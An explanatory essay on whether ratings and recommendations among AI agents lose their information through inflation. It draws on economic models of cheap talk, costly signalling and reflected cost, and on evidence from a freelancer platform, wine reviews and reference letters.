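# Rating inflation among AI agents: will their recommendations of one another stay informative?

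## What does it mean for a recommendation to lose its information?

Rating inflation occurs when the same performance earns a higher rating than it used to. People often suspect it in college grades, and Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, found it in the scores that employers give freelancers on a large online labour market. AI agents now rate one another too, and their ratings could inflate in the same way.

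An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, with software that lets it work in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). Agents write code, process documents and arrange bookings, and some pass parts of a job to other agents.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out several options for an agent with work to hand over. The agent can do the job itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, hire an outside agent it already trusts, or hire one it has never worked with. Recommendations matter most in the last case, because the hiring agent has no experience of its own to go on. Inspecting the result afterwards helps with some jobs, such as mathematical proofs and code, which a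 computer can check or test. But checking open-ended research takes expensive expert labour, and discovering that an agent has deleted a database does not restore it.

In mid-2026, it was still fairly unusual for AI agents that didn't know each other to interact. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly kept their agents in-house or gave outward-facing ones narrow jobs with strict guardrails, and they rarely connected agents to each other on purpose. Consumers' agents had more freedom and were starting to use company services as customers. On the open internet, nobody vouches for an unknown agent, so it is distrusted by default. Public registries such as ERC-8004, which *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines, publish feedback on agents to fill that gap.

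### Who vouches, and in what form

A recommendation involves a rater, who vouches for a rated agent, and a relying party, who uses the recommendation to make a decision. The relying party may be a person, a company or another agent, and one agent can play different roles in different transactions.

A vouching signal is a way for one party to tell others how reliable another party is. One example is a star rating, which reduces an opinion to a number. An upvote reduces it to a single mark of approval, which a platform then counts. A written recommendation gives reasons, but the reader has to guess how generous the writer usually is with praise. A signed attestation is a statement with a cryptographic signature, which lets anyone confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it since.

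Signed attestations matter most in chains of delegation. Suppose agent A hires B, and B hires C for part of the work. A may be unable to monitor C. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C, write a short report with a quality score of, say, 0.87, sign it and send it to A. A is then relying on B's competence as a judge. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar but portable record, the verifiable credential. A marketplace signs a record of a seller's performance, the seller keeps it, and a future buyer checks the signature. The buyer should trust the credential only if it trusts the issuer, because the signature proves who issued the praise, and a marketplace that praises every seller can sign as validly as a careful one.

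Upvotes have a different weakness, because voters may be judging something other than reliability. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) took the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and had a language model score three comments by each for trustworthiness. The correlation between those scores and the commenters' upvotes was 0.03, which is close to zero. The result is only as good as the model's judgment, but it suggests that recommendations can be uninformative even if they have never been inflated.

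### How much a rating tells the relying party

The likelihood ratio of a rating is how much more often a reliable agent gets it than an unreliable one. If reliable agents get five stars twice as often as unreliable ones, five stars has a ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 means reliable and unreliable agents get the rating equally often, so seeing it shouldn't change anyone's view of whether an agent is reliable.

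Suppose that 100 of 200 agents are reliable, and that two raters can only approve or refuse each agent. The strict rater approves 95 reliable agents and 30 unreliable ones, so 76% of the agents it approves are reliable. The lenient rater approves 99 reliable agents and 90 unreliable ones, so 52% of the agents it approves are reliable, compared with 50% of all agents before any rating.

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
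|---|---|---|
| Approves reliable agents | 95% | 99% |
| Approves unreliable agents | 30% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 3.17 | 1.10 |
| Chance that an approved agent is reliable | 76% | 52% |
| Chance that a refused agent is reliable | 7% | 9% |
| Share of all agents refused | 37.5% | 5.5% |

The lenient rater approves slightly more good agents than the strict one does, but nearly all the lost information comes from the bad agents it approves. Its refusals are still almost as strong evidence that an agent is bad as the strict rater's. But it refuses so few agents that the relying party usually sees an approval and learns almost nothing from it.

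Whether a 52% chance of reliability is useful depends on the stakes. Suppose the relying party gains 1 from a good hire and loses 2 from a bad one. Hiring is then worthwhile only when the chance of reliability is above two thirds. The strict rater's approval meets that threshold but the lenient rater's does not, so a party relying on the lenient rater would do best to turn everyone away, approved or not.

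Many lenient approvals could in principle make up for one strict one. If raters make their mistakes independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so twelve approvals at 1.10 each come to about 3.1, roughly the strength of a single strict approval. But the mistakes of AI raters may well not be independent. Reid and colleagues point out that when operators run many agents from one specification, a single flaw can repeat identically across all of them. Twelve approvals from twelve copies may therefore be worth little more than one.

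The ratio also differs from the success rate of approved agents, which is easier to observe and can mislead. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians who face the same problem with diagnostic tests, stresses that the final probability depends on how common the disease is, but the ratio does not. If 80% of agents were reliable to begin with, 81% of the agents approved by the lenient rater would be reliable, compared with 93% of those approved by the strict rater. A platform with lenient raters could therefore advertise that four in five of its approved agents do good work, even though its ratings added almost no information.

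### Shift, ceiling compression and collapse

People use "inflation" for rating changes that affect a relying party in very different ways. Suppose every rater on a scale from 1 to 10 starts adding 2 to the mark they honestly believe in. An agent worth 5 now gets a 7, and anyone who knows the habit can subtract 2 to recover the original mark. This doesn't work at the top of the scale, where agents worth 8, 9 and 10 all get a 10 because it is the highest mark. Subtracting 2 gives 8, which is wrong for two of the three, and no later correction can separate them.

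The lower part of that scale has simply shifted. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026), a study of how prompts to leave a review affect online ratings, argues that researchers often confuse a change of scale with a change of information, and that a reader who knows the new scale can still learn as much as before. This holds even if averages cluster near the top, as long as they stay distinct and the reader knows what the small differences mean.

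However, a shift is harmless only if the reader knows its size and all raters shift together. If half of them add 2 and the other half add nothing, a 7 could be a true 5 or a true 7. Inflation also makes old and new scores hard to compare, as Filippas and colleagues note, and a lifetime average mixes the two. If scores rise by 2, a relying party with a fixed rule, such as "hire anyone with 8 or more", will accept agents worth 6 until somebody changes the rule.

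Ceiling compression happens when agents of different quality all receive the top mark, as the agents worth 8, 9 and 10 did, so the relying party can't tell them apart by their ratings. How much information is lost depends on how good the agents are. If most are worth 4 or 5, adding 2 to each rating loses very little, but if most are strong, it removes most of the distinctions anyone would care about.

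A rating has collapsed when it no longer changes what a relying party should believe. If the raters in the example added 9 instead of 2, every agent would get a 10, and a 10 would mean nothing. Real systems are more likely to approach this state than to reach it. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) models a market in which sellers gain from a high rating and can pay to get one. As the reward grows, sellers whom buyers could once tell apart all receive the top label, and the value of the ratings to buyers falls towards zero. A low label is still informative, but few buyers see one. The lenient rater in the table has moved some way towards collapse, because its refusals are damning but rare.

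### When cheap talk informs

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make as easily when it is false as when it is true. A five-star rating is cheap talk if an agent can issue it instantly and with no consequences for itself. Such statements can still carry information if the speaker and the listener want sufficiently similar things. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If a demanding job would overwhelm her when she is weak and an easy one would bore her when she is able, she tells the truth, because a lie would land her in the wrong job. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she always claims to be able, and the employer learns nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker who wants to exaggerate somewhat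 can still communicate a broad range, though not an exact value, and can convey more when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer.

Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the rater wants the relying party to think the agent better than it is by an amount *b*. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, works through the case where both parties' losses grow with the square of the error. For the rater to have no reason to misreport, each band of quality that a rating can report must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With *b* at 0.05, at most three bands are possible, 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. With *b* at 0.1, at most two are possible, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. At 0.25 or more, ratings carry no information. Because the top band is always the widest, a mild upward bias produces something very like ceiling compression, even though the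 relying party knows about the bias and allows for it.

If a rater wants every agent hired, whatever its quality, its recommendation can't inform a simple hire-or-reject decision. It can still give some information when the choice is between agents. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two goods cares only about making a sale, and telling the buyer which good is better raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. The seller neither gains nor loses by naming the wrong good, and Wolitzky doubts that it would stay honest if it had even a slight private preference between the two.

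There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which listeners ignore everything and speakers therefore have no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when people share a language and an interest in being understood, and experiments give them some support. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports that laboratory subjects conveyed less as their interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but consistently told more of the truth than predicted. Those subjects were people, and how far AI raters behave the same way is a separate empirical question.

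### When costly signals inform

A costly signal is an act that conveys information because it costs more for those who lack the quality it advertises. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) worked this out for education. In its example, workers are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer who cannot tell them apart. Education up to level *y* costs the less able workers *y* and the more able workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it brings a raise of 1. If that level is between 1 and 2, reaching it costs the less able workers more than the raise and the more able workers less, so only the more able workers do it. The employer's belief that educated workers are more able is then correct, even though education in the example teaches workers nothing.

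The certificate separates the two groups because it costs one group more than the other. If it cost everyone 0.5, both groups would buy it, and at 1.5 neither would. Similarly, a relying party learns little about an agent from a flat fee for posting a rating. A deposit that the rater forfeits if the agent fails is more informative, because it costs the rater more on average for a bad agent than for a good one. Spence had in mind applicants who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, so employers have to rely on the signal's cost instead. An agent that its owner creates for one task and then deletes is in much the same position.

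Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where a speaker can lie without penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can stay silent but cannot lie, as the two ends of a continuum. Most ratings probably fall somewhere in between. Raters there are penalized for some statements and not for others, and it matters a good deal whether the penalty is for false praise or for honest criticism.

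## How far have human ratings and recommendation letters inflated?

People's ratings of one another often cluster near the top of the scale, but a high or rising average doesn't prove inflation. Filippas and colleagues list several ways freelancers' scores could rise on an online labour market while employers' standards stayed the same. Better search tools might match employers with more suitable workers, weak workers might leave, the rest might gain experience, and prices might fall. Employers would then be more satisfied, and the higher scores would be accurate. To measure inflation, researchers have to estimate how much of the rise comes from greater satisfaction, which they can't observe directly.

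### Separating satisfaction from standards

In the market that Filippas and colleagues studied, employers hire people for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer writes a short comment and scores the worker from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including skill, communication and keeping to the schedule. The platform combines these into one score. Over six years, the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%, while the share with three stars or fewer fell from nearly 30% to almost none. Filippas and colleagues rule out fake reviews as the cause, because only an employer who had completed a contract could rate the worker, and the platform weighted each score by the money paid.

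The researchers estimated satisfaction from employers' written comments. Employers can be franker in a comment than in a score, because a worker finds it harder to complain about tone than about a missing star, and the platform didn't average the comments or display them prominently. The researchers trained a statistical model on 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter of their data to predict the number of stars employers gave at that time from the words and phrases they used. They then applied the model to later comments to estimate the scores those employers would have given under the original standards.

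By early 2016 the average score had risen from 3.96 to 4.86, but the average score predicted from the comments had risen only to 4.25. More positive comments therefore account for 0.29 of the 0.90-star rise, and inflation accounts for the other 0.61, or about 68%.

A model trained on 10,555 comments from a later period gave a lower figure of about 57%. The researchers also compared scores without a model, using 7,300 pairs of identical sentences, one from 2008 and one from 2015. The same sentence came with 0.11 more stars on average in 2015, about half of the overall rise between those years. The increase was much larger for some sentences. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

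| Comparison | Rise in average score | Part due to lower standards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the earliest comments | 0.90 stars | 0.61 stars | 67.7% |
| Model trained on later comments | 0.90 stars | 0.51 stars | 56.6% |
| Identical sentences, 2008 and 2015 | 0.21 stars | 0.11 stars | 52.3% |

The model-based estimates assume that employers with different levels of satisfaction write different comments. If pleased and delighted employers both write "good job", a shift from pleased to delighted would raise the stars without changing the text, and the method would count a real improvement as inflation. The estimates also assume that the model doesn't systematically score later comments too low, which it might do if employers began to praise workers in phrases that were missing from the early comments. Comparing identical sentences helps with unfamiliar phrases, but not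 with employers who write the same comment at different levels of satisfaction.

Other errors would make the estimates too low. Comments can inflate too. One employer in the data described a job as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". If "great" has come to mean what "good" used to mean, the model counts the stronger word as extra satisfaction. It also counts extra satisfaction if employers have become easier to please, even though the work is no better.

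From June 2014 to February 2015, the platform also asked employers to rate privately, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to recommend the worker to a friend or colleague. It promised not to show the answers to workers or other employers. The private scores fell while the public scores for the same contracts rose slightly, and after nine months the two had moved 3.5 percentage points apart. Since the same employers were judging the same contracts, better work probably doesn't explain the rise in public scores during those months. The comments grew warmer as the private scores fell, which suggests the comments were inflating too.

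Filippas and colleagues changed their estimate between drafts. In 2017, they attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards, and in 2019 and 2020 they put the figure at more than half. In the summary of the version published in *Marketing Science* in 2022, they say only that "much of" the rise is inflation. They also write of "likely causes", whereas in the 2020 draft they claimed to have identified the root cause.

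The 2022 summary reports that average ratings rose in five marketplaces. Four of them are a rival labour market, a home-sharing platform, a rental market for a durable good and a market for services. Only the fifth had records detailed enough to separate inflation from greater satisfaction. In the other four, better service could also have raised the average. The estimate of a half to two thirds therefore applies only to the fifth market.

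### Ratings of products

Fear of angry freelancers doesn't seem to explain all rating inflation, because wine ratings have inflated too. Janssen and Ribar (2025), in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, applied a similar method to about 5.45 million English-language reviews from Vivino, a wine marketplace where users post ratings and tasting notes. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the average their model predicted from the review text stayed at about 3.76.

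They had expected experts to resist inflation, because an expert's followers would notice a change in standards. But ratings by experts, whom they identified by signs such as a large following, rose by 0.20 points, compared with 0.15 for everyone else. Experts' scores matched the accompanying text more closely, so their ratings may be more informative at any one time and still drift upwards.

The way the wine reviews were sampled could account for part of the rise. The data include at most the 100 most recent reviews of each wine, so the older reviews probably come mostly from wines that few people review, and less popular wines tend to score lower on Vivino.

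Filippas and colleagues cite two studies of Amazon in which the average product review became more negative over time. One explanation is that the people who value a product most buy it first, and later buyers like it less. A rise or fall in the average rating therefore doesn't prove that raters' standards have changed.

### Letters that rank the applicant

Inflation is harder to measure in recommendation letters because most of them contain no score. One exception is the standardized letter of evaluation, which medical students in the United States submit when they apply for a residency (specialist training) in emergency medicine. According to *Lower-Third Standardized Letters of Evaluation in Emergency Medicine*, it is one of the most important parts of the application, possibly the most important. The writer fills in a template that ranks the applicant in the top tenth, top third, middle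 third or lower third of those applying to the specialty.

Rankings like these let a researcher measure exaggeration without knowing how good any of the applicants were. Only a third of all applicants can belong in the top third, so if writers placed 60% of them there, at least 27 of every 60 placements would be wrong.

A count of ranks is less reliable evidence of inflation when it covers only part of the population. A prestigious programme may really teach stronger students than most, and a residency only sees letters for the people who apply to it. Gowman, Dazzo and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Non-Uniform Grade Distribution*, examined 270 letters that one residency received in 2020–21 and found that the ranks were unevenly distributed. The letters were also unusual because Covid restrictions had limited placements in emergency medicine, so residencies accepted letters from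 placements in other specialties.

The letters also report how a programme distributes its grades and rankings. *Emergency Medicine Clerkship Grading Scheme, Grade, and Rank-List Distribution* (Mannix, Beardsley and colleagues, 2024) compiles these distributions from the letters for everyone who applied to either of two residencies in different regions in 2022–23. Someone reading a single letter can also use them to interpret its ranking, because "top third" is stronger praise from a programme that places 30% of its students there than from one that places 70%.

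A letter's strength can also depend on who writes it. *A Comparison of Standardized Letters of Evaluation for Emergency Medicine Residency Applicants* (Wilson, Laoteppitaks and Chandra, 2020) covers 721 applicants who each had a letter from their own institution and another from elsewhere. The two letters differed significantly in where the writers expected to rank the applicant. Since the applicant was the same, the gap must come from the writers or from differences between the two placements. A recent revision of the letter template shows whether a writer works at a site that trains residents, and *Variability in Standardized Letters of Evaluation* (Gore, Hegarty and colleagues, 2026) compares letters from sites that do with letters from sites that don't.

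However, counts from a single season can't show whether standards have fallen. An overcrowded top third would show that writers exaggerate, but to show inflation in the sense used here, a researcher would need comparable letters from many seasons and a separate measure of how good the applicants were.

### How well letters predict performance

Letters can be overwhelmingly positive even when every writer is honest. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) points out that applicants don't ask people who dislike them for a letter, and that many people refuse to write one if it would have to be weak. Most bad letters are therefore never written. This removes information much as leniency does, but asking writers to be stricter wouldn't restore it.

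A better test is whether people with stronger letters go on to do better. Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones (2014), in *A Meta‐analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions*, combined the existing studies, which covered outcomes including grades, performance ratings, research output and degree completion. Letters were positively but weakly correlated with most of these outcomes. They did add some information about who would complete a degree, beyond other common admissions measures.

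*What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* compared 76 characteristics of 437 letters with the students' later performance at one medical school. Seven characteristics were associated with performance, and three remained significant when the researchers considered them together. Students whose writers called them "the best" among their peers, or whose writers were employers or supervisors, were more likely to join an honour society. Students whose letters contained a comment that wasn't positive were more likely to finish near the bottom of the class.

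About four of the 76 characteristics would pass the usual significance test by chance, so some of these findings may not replicate. The result for critical comments is at least plausible, because if nearly every letter is full of praise, a writer who includes a reservation probably has a good reason.

The study probably also understates how useful letters are to an admissions committee. It included only students the school admitted, so it could not show whether the applicants with the worst letters would have struggled.

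### A field experiment with reference letters

Prediction studies don't show whether letters improve their readers' decisions. Abel, Burger and Piraino tested this in *The Value of Reference Letters* (2020) with unemployed young people in South Africa. They designed a reference letter form on which a former employer rates a job seeker's skills from "below average" to "very good". They encouraged 441 job seekers to have one filled in, and 31% returned it. They then applied for real vacancies on behalf of those who did, attaching the letter to only some of the applications.

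Across 2,050 job applications, employers responded to 4.2% of those without a recommendation letter and 6.7% of those with one. The letters also raised the rate of interview requests from 2.4% to 3.9%. Women accounted for the increase, and the effect for men was close to zero.

The letters also helped employers pick more able applicants. All the job seekers had taken a numeracy and literacy test, and employers never saw the results. Without letters, applicants at the 90th percentile on the test got a response 1.8 percentage points more often than those at the 10th. With letters, the gap was 6.3 points. The former employers rated generously, averaging 4.9 out of 6, but their ratings still correlated with the test results, at about 0.36 for literacy and 0.30 for numeracy. An association remained after the researchers allowed for education and school grades.

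An applicant's chance of an interview rose with the ratings in their letter, but fell sharply when the ratings were all perfect. Abel and colleagues suggest that employers found uniformly perfect ratings implausible and ignored them. This was a mistake, because the applicants with perfect letters had done best on the test. A top mark can therefore contain information that relying parties ignore because they no longer believe it. The evidence for this is thin, though, because only 11% of the letters were perfect, or about 15 people.

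In a second experiment, the researchers encouraged half of another 1,267 job seekers to get a letter and let them use it however they liked. After three months, 11.7% of the women in the comparison group had work, and the rate was 5.9 percentage points higher among the women encouraged to get a letter. The researchers detected no effect for men or for the sample as a whole.

These results are good evidence that a generous recommendation can still be useful, but weaker evidence about a system in which everyone has a letter. Fewer than 5% of job seekers in this market had been using one, so former employers had little reason to try to outdo each other's praise. The form probably also helped make the letters useful, since only 28% of 30 letters already in circulation described the worker's skills. Abel and colleagues sent some employers several letters for the same vacancy and found no sign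 that each letter then counted for less, but they note that their experiment was too small to detect this reliably. They also cite an earlier study in which fictitious letters didn't raise responses overall.

### How much information survives inflation

The labour market data can be used to estimate how informative a heavily inflated rating still is. Before the platform introduced its private scale from 0 to 10, it asked employers privately whether they would hire the same worker again for a similar project. For each answer, Filippas and colleagues report how often employers gave a public score above 4.75 stars.

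| Private answer: would you hire this worker again? | Share of employers | Share of these giving the top public score |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

Many employers were less critical in public. Of those who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4% gave four stars or more. But the top score was still informative. If we count the two favourable answers as satisfied and the two unfavourable ones as dissatisfied, about 90% of satisfied employers gave the top score, compared with 26% of dissatisfied ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, slightly higher than the strict rater's 3.17 in the earlier example, even though about 81% of all scores were at the top. A top score raised the chance that the employer was satisfied from 85% to 95%, and any lower score reduced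 it to about 43%.

The top score was much worse at separating good workers from excellent ones. Employers who would definitely rehire a worker gave the top score only 1.3 times as often as those who would probably do so. Ties also became far more common as ratings rose. Two workers picked at random, with one rating each, would both have had five stars about 11% of the time when a third of ratings were perfect, and about 72% of the time when 85% were.

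These figures measure whether a public score matches the same employer's private opinion, not how well it predicts the worker's performance in their next job, which would probably be harder. The platform didn't ask for private opinions in its early years, so there is no way to tell how much more informative the scores were before they inflated.

A long record can make up for some of the compression. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) fitted a model to eBay, where scores also cluster near the top, and calculated that 25 transactions were enough to classify a seller correctly more than 95% of the time. But the buyers in those first 25 transactions have less to go on. Similarly, when a freelancer has only two or three five-star ratings, clients can't easily tell whether the work was adequate or excellent.

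## Why do raters inflate even when nobody cheats?

Scores on the labour market described above inflated even though the raters were all real employers. Filippas and colleagues attribute this to reflected cost, the part of the harm from a bad rating that falls back on the rater. A worker who loses income because of a bad rating may complain, criticize the employer elsewhere or refuse to work for them again. Other workers can look up the ratings an employer has given and may avoid a strict one. The employer may also feel guilty. In a survey by the platform, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave a more positive public rating.

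### A model of reflected cost

In Filippas and colleagues' model, employers hire workers at random. A share *h* of workers are strong and succeed at a job with probability *s*, and the rest are weak and succeed with probability *w*. After the job, the employer rates the worker good or bad. The next employer sees only that rating and pays the worker what the job is worth on average, given the rating.

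After a success, every employer gives a good rating. After a failure, an employer who tells the truth gains *b*, which could be the satisfaction of being honest or a platform's reward for accuracy. But the bad rating cuts the worker's next wage by *L*, and the employer bears a share *c* of that loss. The employer therefore lies when *b* is at most *c* × *L*. Employers differ in *c* because some are more exposed to complaints or more prone to guilt.

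*L* depends on how honest the other employers are. Let *p* be the share of employers who report failures truthfully, and *k* the share of all jobs that fail, which is *h*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *w*). A worker with a bad rating is strong with probability *h*(1 − *s*)/*k*. This doesn't depend on *p*, because only truthful employers give bad ratings, and they give them to every worker who fails. A worker with a good rating is strong with probability *h*(1 − *p*(1 − *s*))/(1 − *pk*). This probability falls as *p* falls, because more of the workers with good ratings have failed.

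The wage loss is the gap between these two probabilities multiplied by *s* − *w*, the extra value of a strong worker. It simplifies to

*L*(*p*) = *h*(1 − *h*)(*s* − *w*)² / (*k* − *pk*²)

The market is in equilibrium when no employer wants to switch between lying and telling the truth, so that

*p* = *F*(*b* / *L*(*p*))

where *F*(*x*) is the share of employers whose *c* is below *x*. The right-hand side falls as *p* rises, so there is only one solution.

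Suppose half the workers are strong, strong workers succeed 90% of the time and weak ones 50%, and *c* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then 30% of jobs fail, and *L* is 0.04/(0.3 − 0.09*p*). The equilibrium share of truthful employers is 7.5*b*/(1 + 2.25*b*), capped at 100%.

| | *b* = 0.19 or more | *b* = 0.10 | *b* = 0.02 | *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers truthful about failures | 100% | 61% | 14% | 0% |
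| Share of all ratings that are good | 70% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Wage loss from a bad rating | 0.190 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.133 |
| Likelihood ratio of a good rating | 1.80 | 1.35 | 1.06 | 1 |
| Chance that a worker with a good rating is strong | 64.3% | 57.5% | 51.5% | 50% |
| Chance that a worker with a bad rating is strong | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | no bad ratings |

A bad rating stays just as informative as long as anyone gives one, because weak workers get it five times as often as strong workers whether 100% or 14% of employers are truthful. As fewer employers are truthful, a good rating becomes nearly uninformative, and by *b* = 0.02 almost everyone has one.

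### Why inflation can stop short of collapse

When more employers lie, a good rating is worth less, so a worker loses less by not getting one. Employers then have less reason to lie, which slows the inflation. Suppose everyone starts out truthful with *b* at 0.10, and only employers who have just had a failed job reconsider whether to lie. The truthful share then falls from 100% to 86%, 77% and 71% in the first three rounds, and levels off at 61%. Filippas and colleagues point out that scores rose quickly and then flattened in the real markets whose whole history they could see.

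Ratings collapse in this model only if even the employer with the lowest *c* prefers to lie. In the example, some employers bear almost none of the worker's loss, so a few stay honest whenever *b* is above zero. If every employer bore at least a fifth of the loss and *b* were 0.02, lying would be worthwhile for all of them, because a fifth of 0.133 is 0.027, which is more than *b*. A small group of raters who bear almost none of the loss can therefore keep bad ratings in use, although good ratings may still carry very little information.

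The researchers' wording was at first much stronger than this. In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) wrote that rational choices by individual raters could put a reputation system on "an inexorable path towards uselessness". In 2019 and 2020, Filippas and colleagues wrote that the outcome in which everyone lies is likely if employers are strategic and self-interested, because *b* is probably small or even zero. In the summary of the published version, they wrote only that ratings "become less informative in the long-run".

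The milder wording fits the evidence better. The researchers themselves cite a review of 90 studies which found that people often prefer to tell the truth, even to someone they will never deal with again. In the market they studied, a top score still had a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 after years of inflation.

The model also differs from their verbal explanation. They argue that inflation feeds on itself because, once nearly everyone has five stars, a lower score harms a worker more than it used to, and employers become even less willing to give one. In the basic model, that harm shrinks as ratings inflate. The model also has only two possible ratings, so it can't show a middling score, such as four stars, turning from acceptable into damaging.

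In an appendix to their 2020 draft, Filippas and colleagues describe a version in which the harm from a bad rating can grow. Some jobs end in disaster, which only weak workers cause and employers always report. As employers stop reporting ordinary failures, a bad rating increasingly means a disaster. For example, the workers could be the same as before, except that weak ones cause a disaster in 20% of jobs and an ordinary failure in 30%. If all employers are truthful, a worker with a bad rating has a 17% chance of being strong, compared with 64% for a worker with a good one. If nobody reports ordinary failures, the figures are 0% and 56%. The gap grows from 48 points to 56, so a bad rating hurts more than at the start. Ratings don't collapse here either, because they still identify the workers who cause disasters.

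The researchers also checked whether scores had become less informative over time. For each quarter, they measured how much of the variation in scores depended on which worker was rated, and treated the rest as noise. The noise rose from 32% of the variation in 2007 to 70% in 2016. Interpreting this rise as lost information assumes that workers' abilities stayed equally spread out. If weak workers had left and the rest were more alike, the rise would overstate the loss. The noise share can also rise because workers complete more jobs per quarter, since the method counts some noise as differences between workers when each has only two or three ratings.

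### What happened when private ratings became public

Filippas and colleagues could test the theory using the platform's private ratings. Other employers couldn't see these ratings, so a bad one couldn't keep the worker from getting a job elsewhere. In the model, anyone with *b* above zero should therefore answer honestly.

Employers were franker in private. As the last section reported, 28.4% of those who would definitely not rehire a worker still gave four or more stars in public. Almost nobody rated a worker well in private but badly in public. Filippas and colleagues also found that employers with a bad private opinion were far more likely to leave no public rating, which keeps bad ratings off the public record without anyone lying.

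In March 2015 the platform announced that it would use the private ratings to calculate a score for each worker's profile. It updated the score only after five new ratings, so workers couldn't tell which employer had given which rating unless all five were the highest or the lowest possible. The private ratings should have stayed the same if employers had inflated their public ratings only because they feared retaliation, but should have started to rise if employers disliked harming workers.

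The private ratings did start to rise. Better hiring could also have raised them, because employers now had a new score to choose workers by. So Filippas and colleagues predicted each private rating from the employer's written comment, as they had done for the public stars. The predictions barely moved after the announcement, while the actual ratings climbed. Across 899,842 contracts, the gap widened by an average of 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. When they compared each employer's ratings before and after the announcement, it widened by about 0.14 points, so a change in who was hiring doesn't explain it. Their preferred estimate is an immediate jump of 0.07 points followed by a rise of 0.011 points a month.

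These are small effects on a score that already averaged more than 9 out of 10. In the 2019 draft, Filippas and colleagues extended the monthly trend in a straight line and concluded that the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years, leaving very little information in the scores. They acknowledged that growth would probably slow near the top, as their model implies, and they left the projection out of the 2020 draft.

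The platform made the change for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. The result depends on the comments being a steady measure of satisfaction, but they had shown some sign of inflating too in the preceding months. If they continued to inflate, the true effect is larger than the estimate. But the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that changed how employers used the private scale in the spring of 2015.

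It is less clear why employers became more generous. Filippas and colleagues think guilt is the more likely reason, because workers could rarely tell which employer had given a rating. They also cite an experiment on Airbnb in which hosts and guests could see each other's reviews only after both had been submitted. This made retaliation much harder but reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.5 percentage points. In the 2020 draft, they add that workers may have begun telling employers how much the private score now mattered, in which case employers were responding to pressure as well as guilt. Both are reflected costs, but a platform could do more to reduce the pressure than the guilt.

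The theory also implies that ratings of products should inflate less than ratings of people, because products can't complain and raters don't feel guilty about criticizing them. Filippas and colleagues note that ratings on product review sites are lower and more spread out. But they also cite a study of a travel site where guests left fewer bad reviews once hotels began replying to them, so even mild social pressure may affect raters. The wine ratings in the last section are harder to explain, since Vivino's users have little reason to fear or pity a winery. Reflected cost is probably one of several causes of inflation.

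### When lying is costly and the scale has a top

Inflation can also arise when raters feel no fear or guilt about giving bad ratings and dislike lying. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* starts from cheap talk by a speaker who wants to exaggerate, and adds a disincentive that grows with the size of the lie, such as the risk of an audit, the work of falsifying evidence or discomfort.

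In the equilibrium Kartik finds, nearly all speakers exaggerate despite this cost, and the listener knows it and marks every claim down. Each rater therefore has to exaggerate, because the listener would mark down a truthful rating too and think the agent worse than it is.

The exaggeration causes no confusion until ratings reach the top of the scale. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the rater wants the relying party to think an agent is 0.25 better than it is, which is enough bias to make cheap talk uninformative. Suppose also that the rater loses as much from a false rating as from a mistake of the same size in the relying party's decision. Solving Kartik's equations for this case gives the following ratings.

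| True quality | Rating given | What the relying party can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | exactly 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.52 | exactly 0.30 |
| just below 0.66 | about 0.90 | its exact quality |
| 0.66 to 1 | 1 | only that it is in this range |

Information is lost only at the top of the scale, an effect called ceiling compression. If the penalty for lying is a quarter as large, the top group includes every agent whose quality is above about 0.28. A larger penalty shrinks this group but never eliminates it. If the scale had no upper limit, the relying party could work out every agent's quality, however much the raters exaggerated.

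Some experimental evidence supports lying costs. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let people in a laboratory communicate by sending free messages, by spending money to show they were serious, or by doing both. Most preferred free messages, but these tended to stop working as the two sides' interests moved apart, and senders with good news then began to spend money to be believed. Kartik's model fitted this behaviour best among those the researchers tested.

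### When relying parties can't tell generosity from quality

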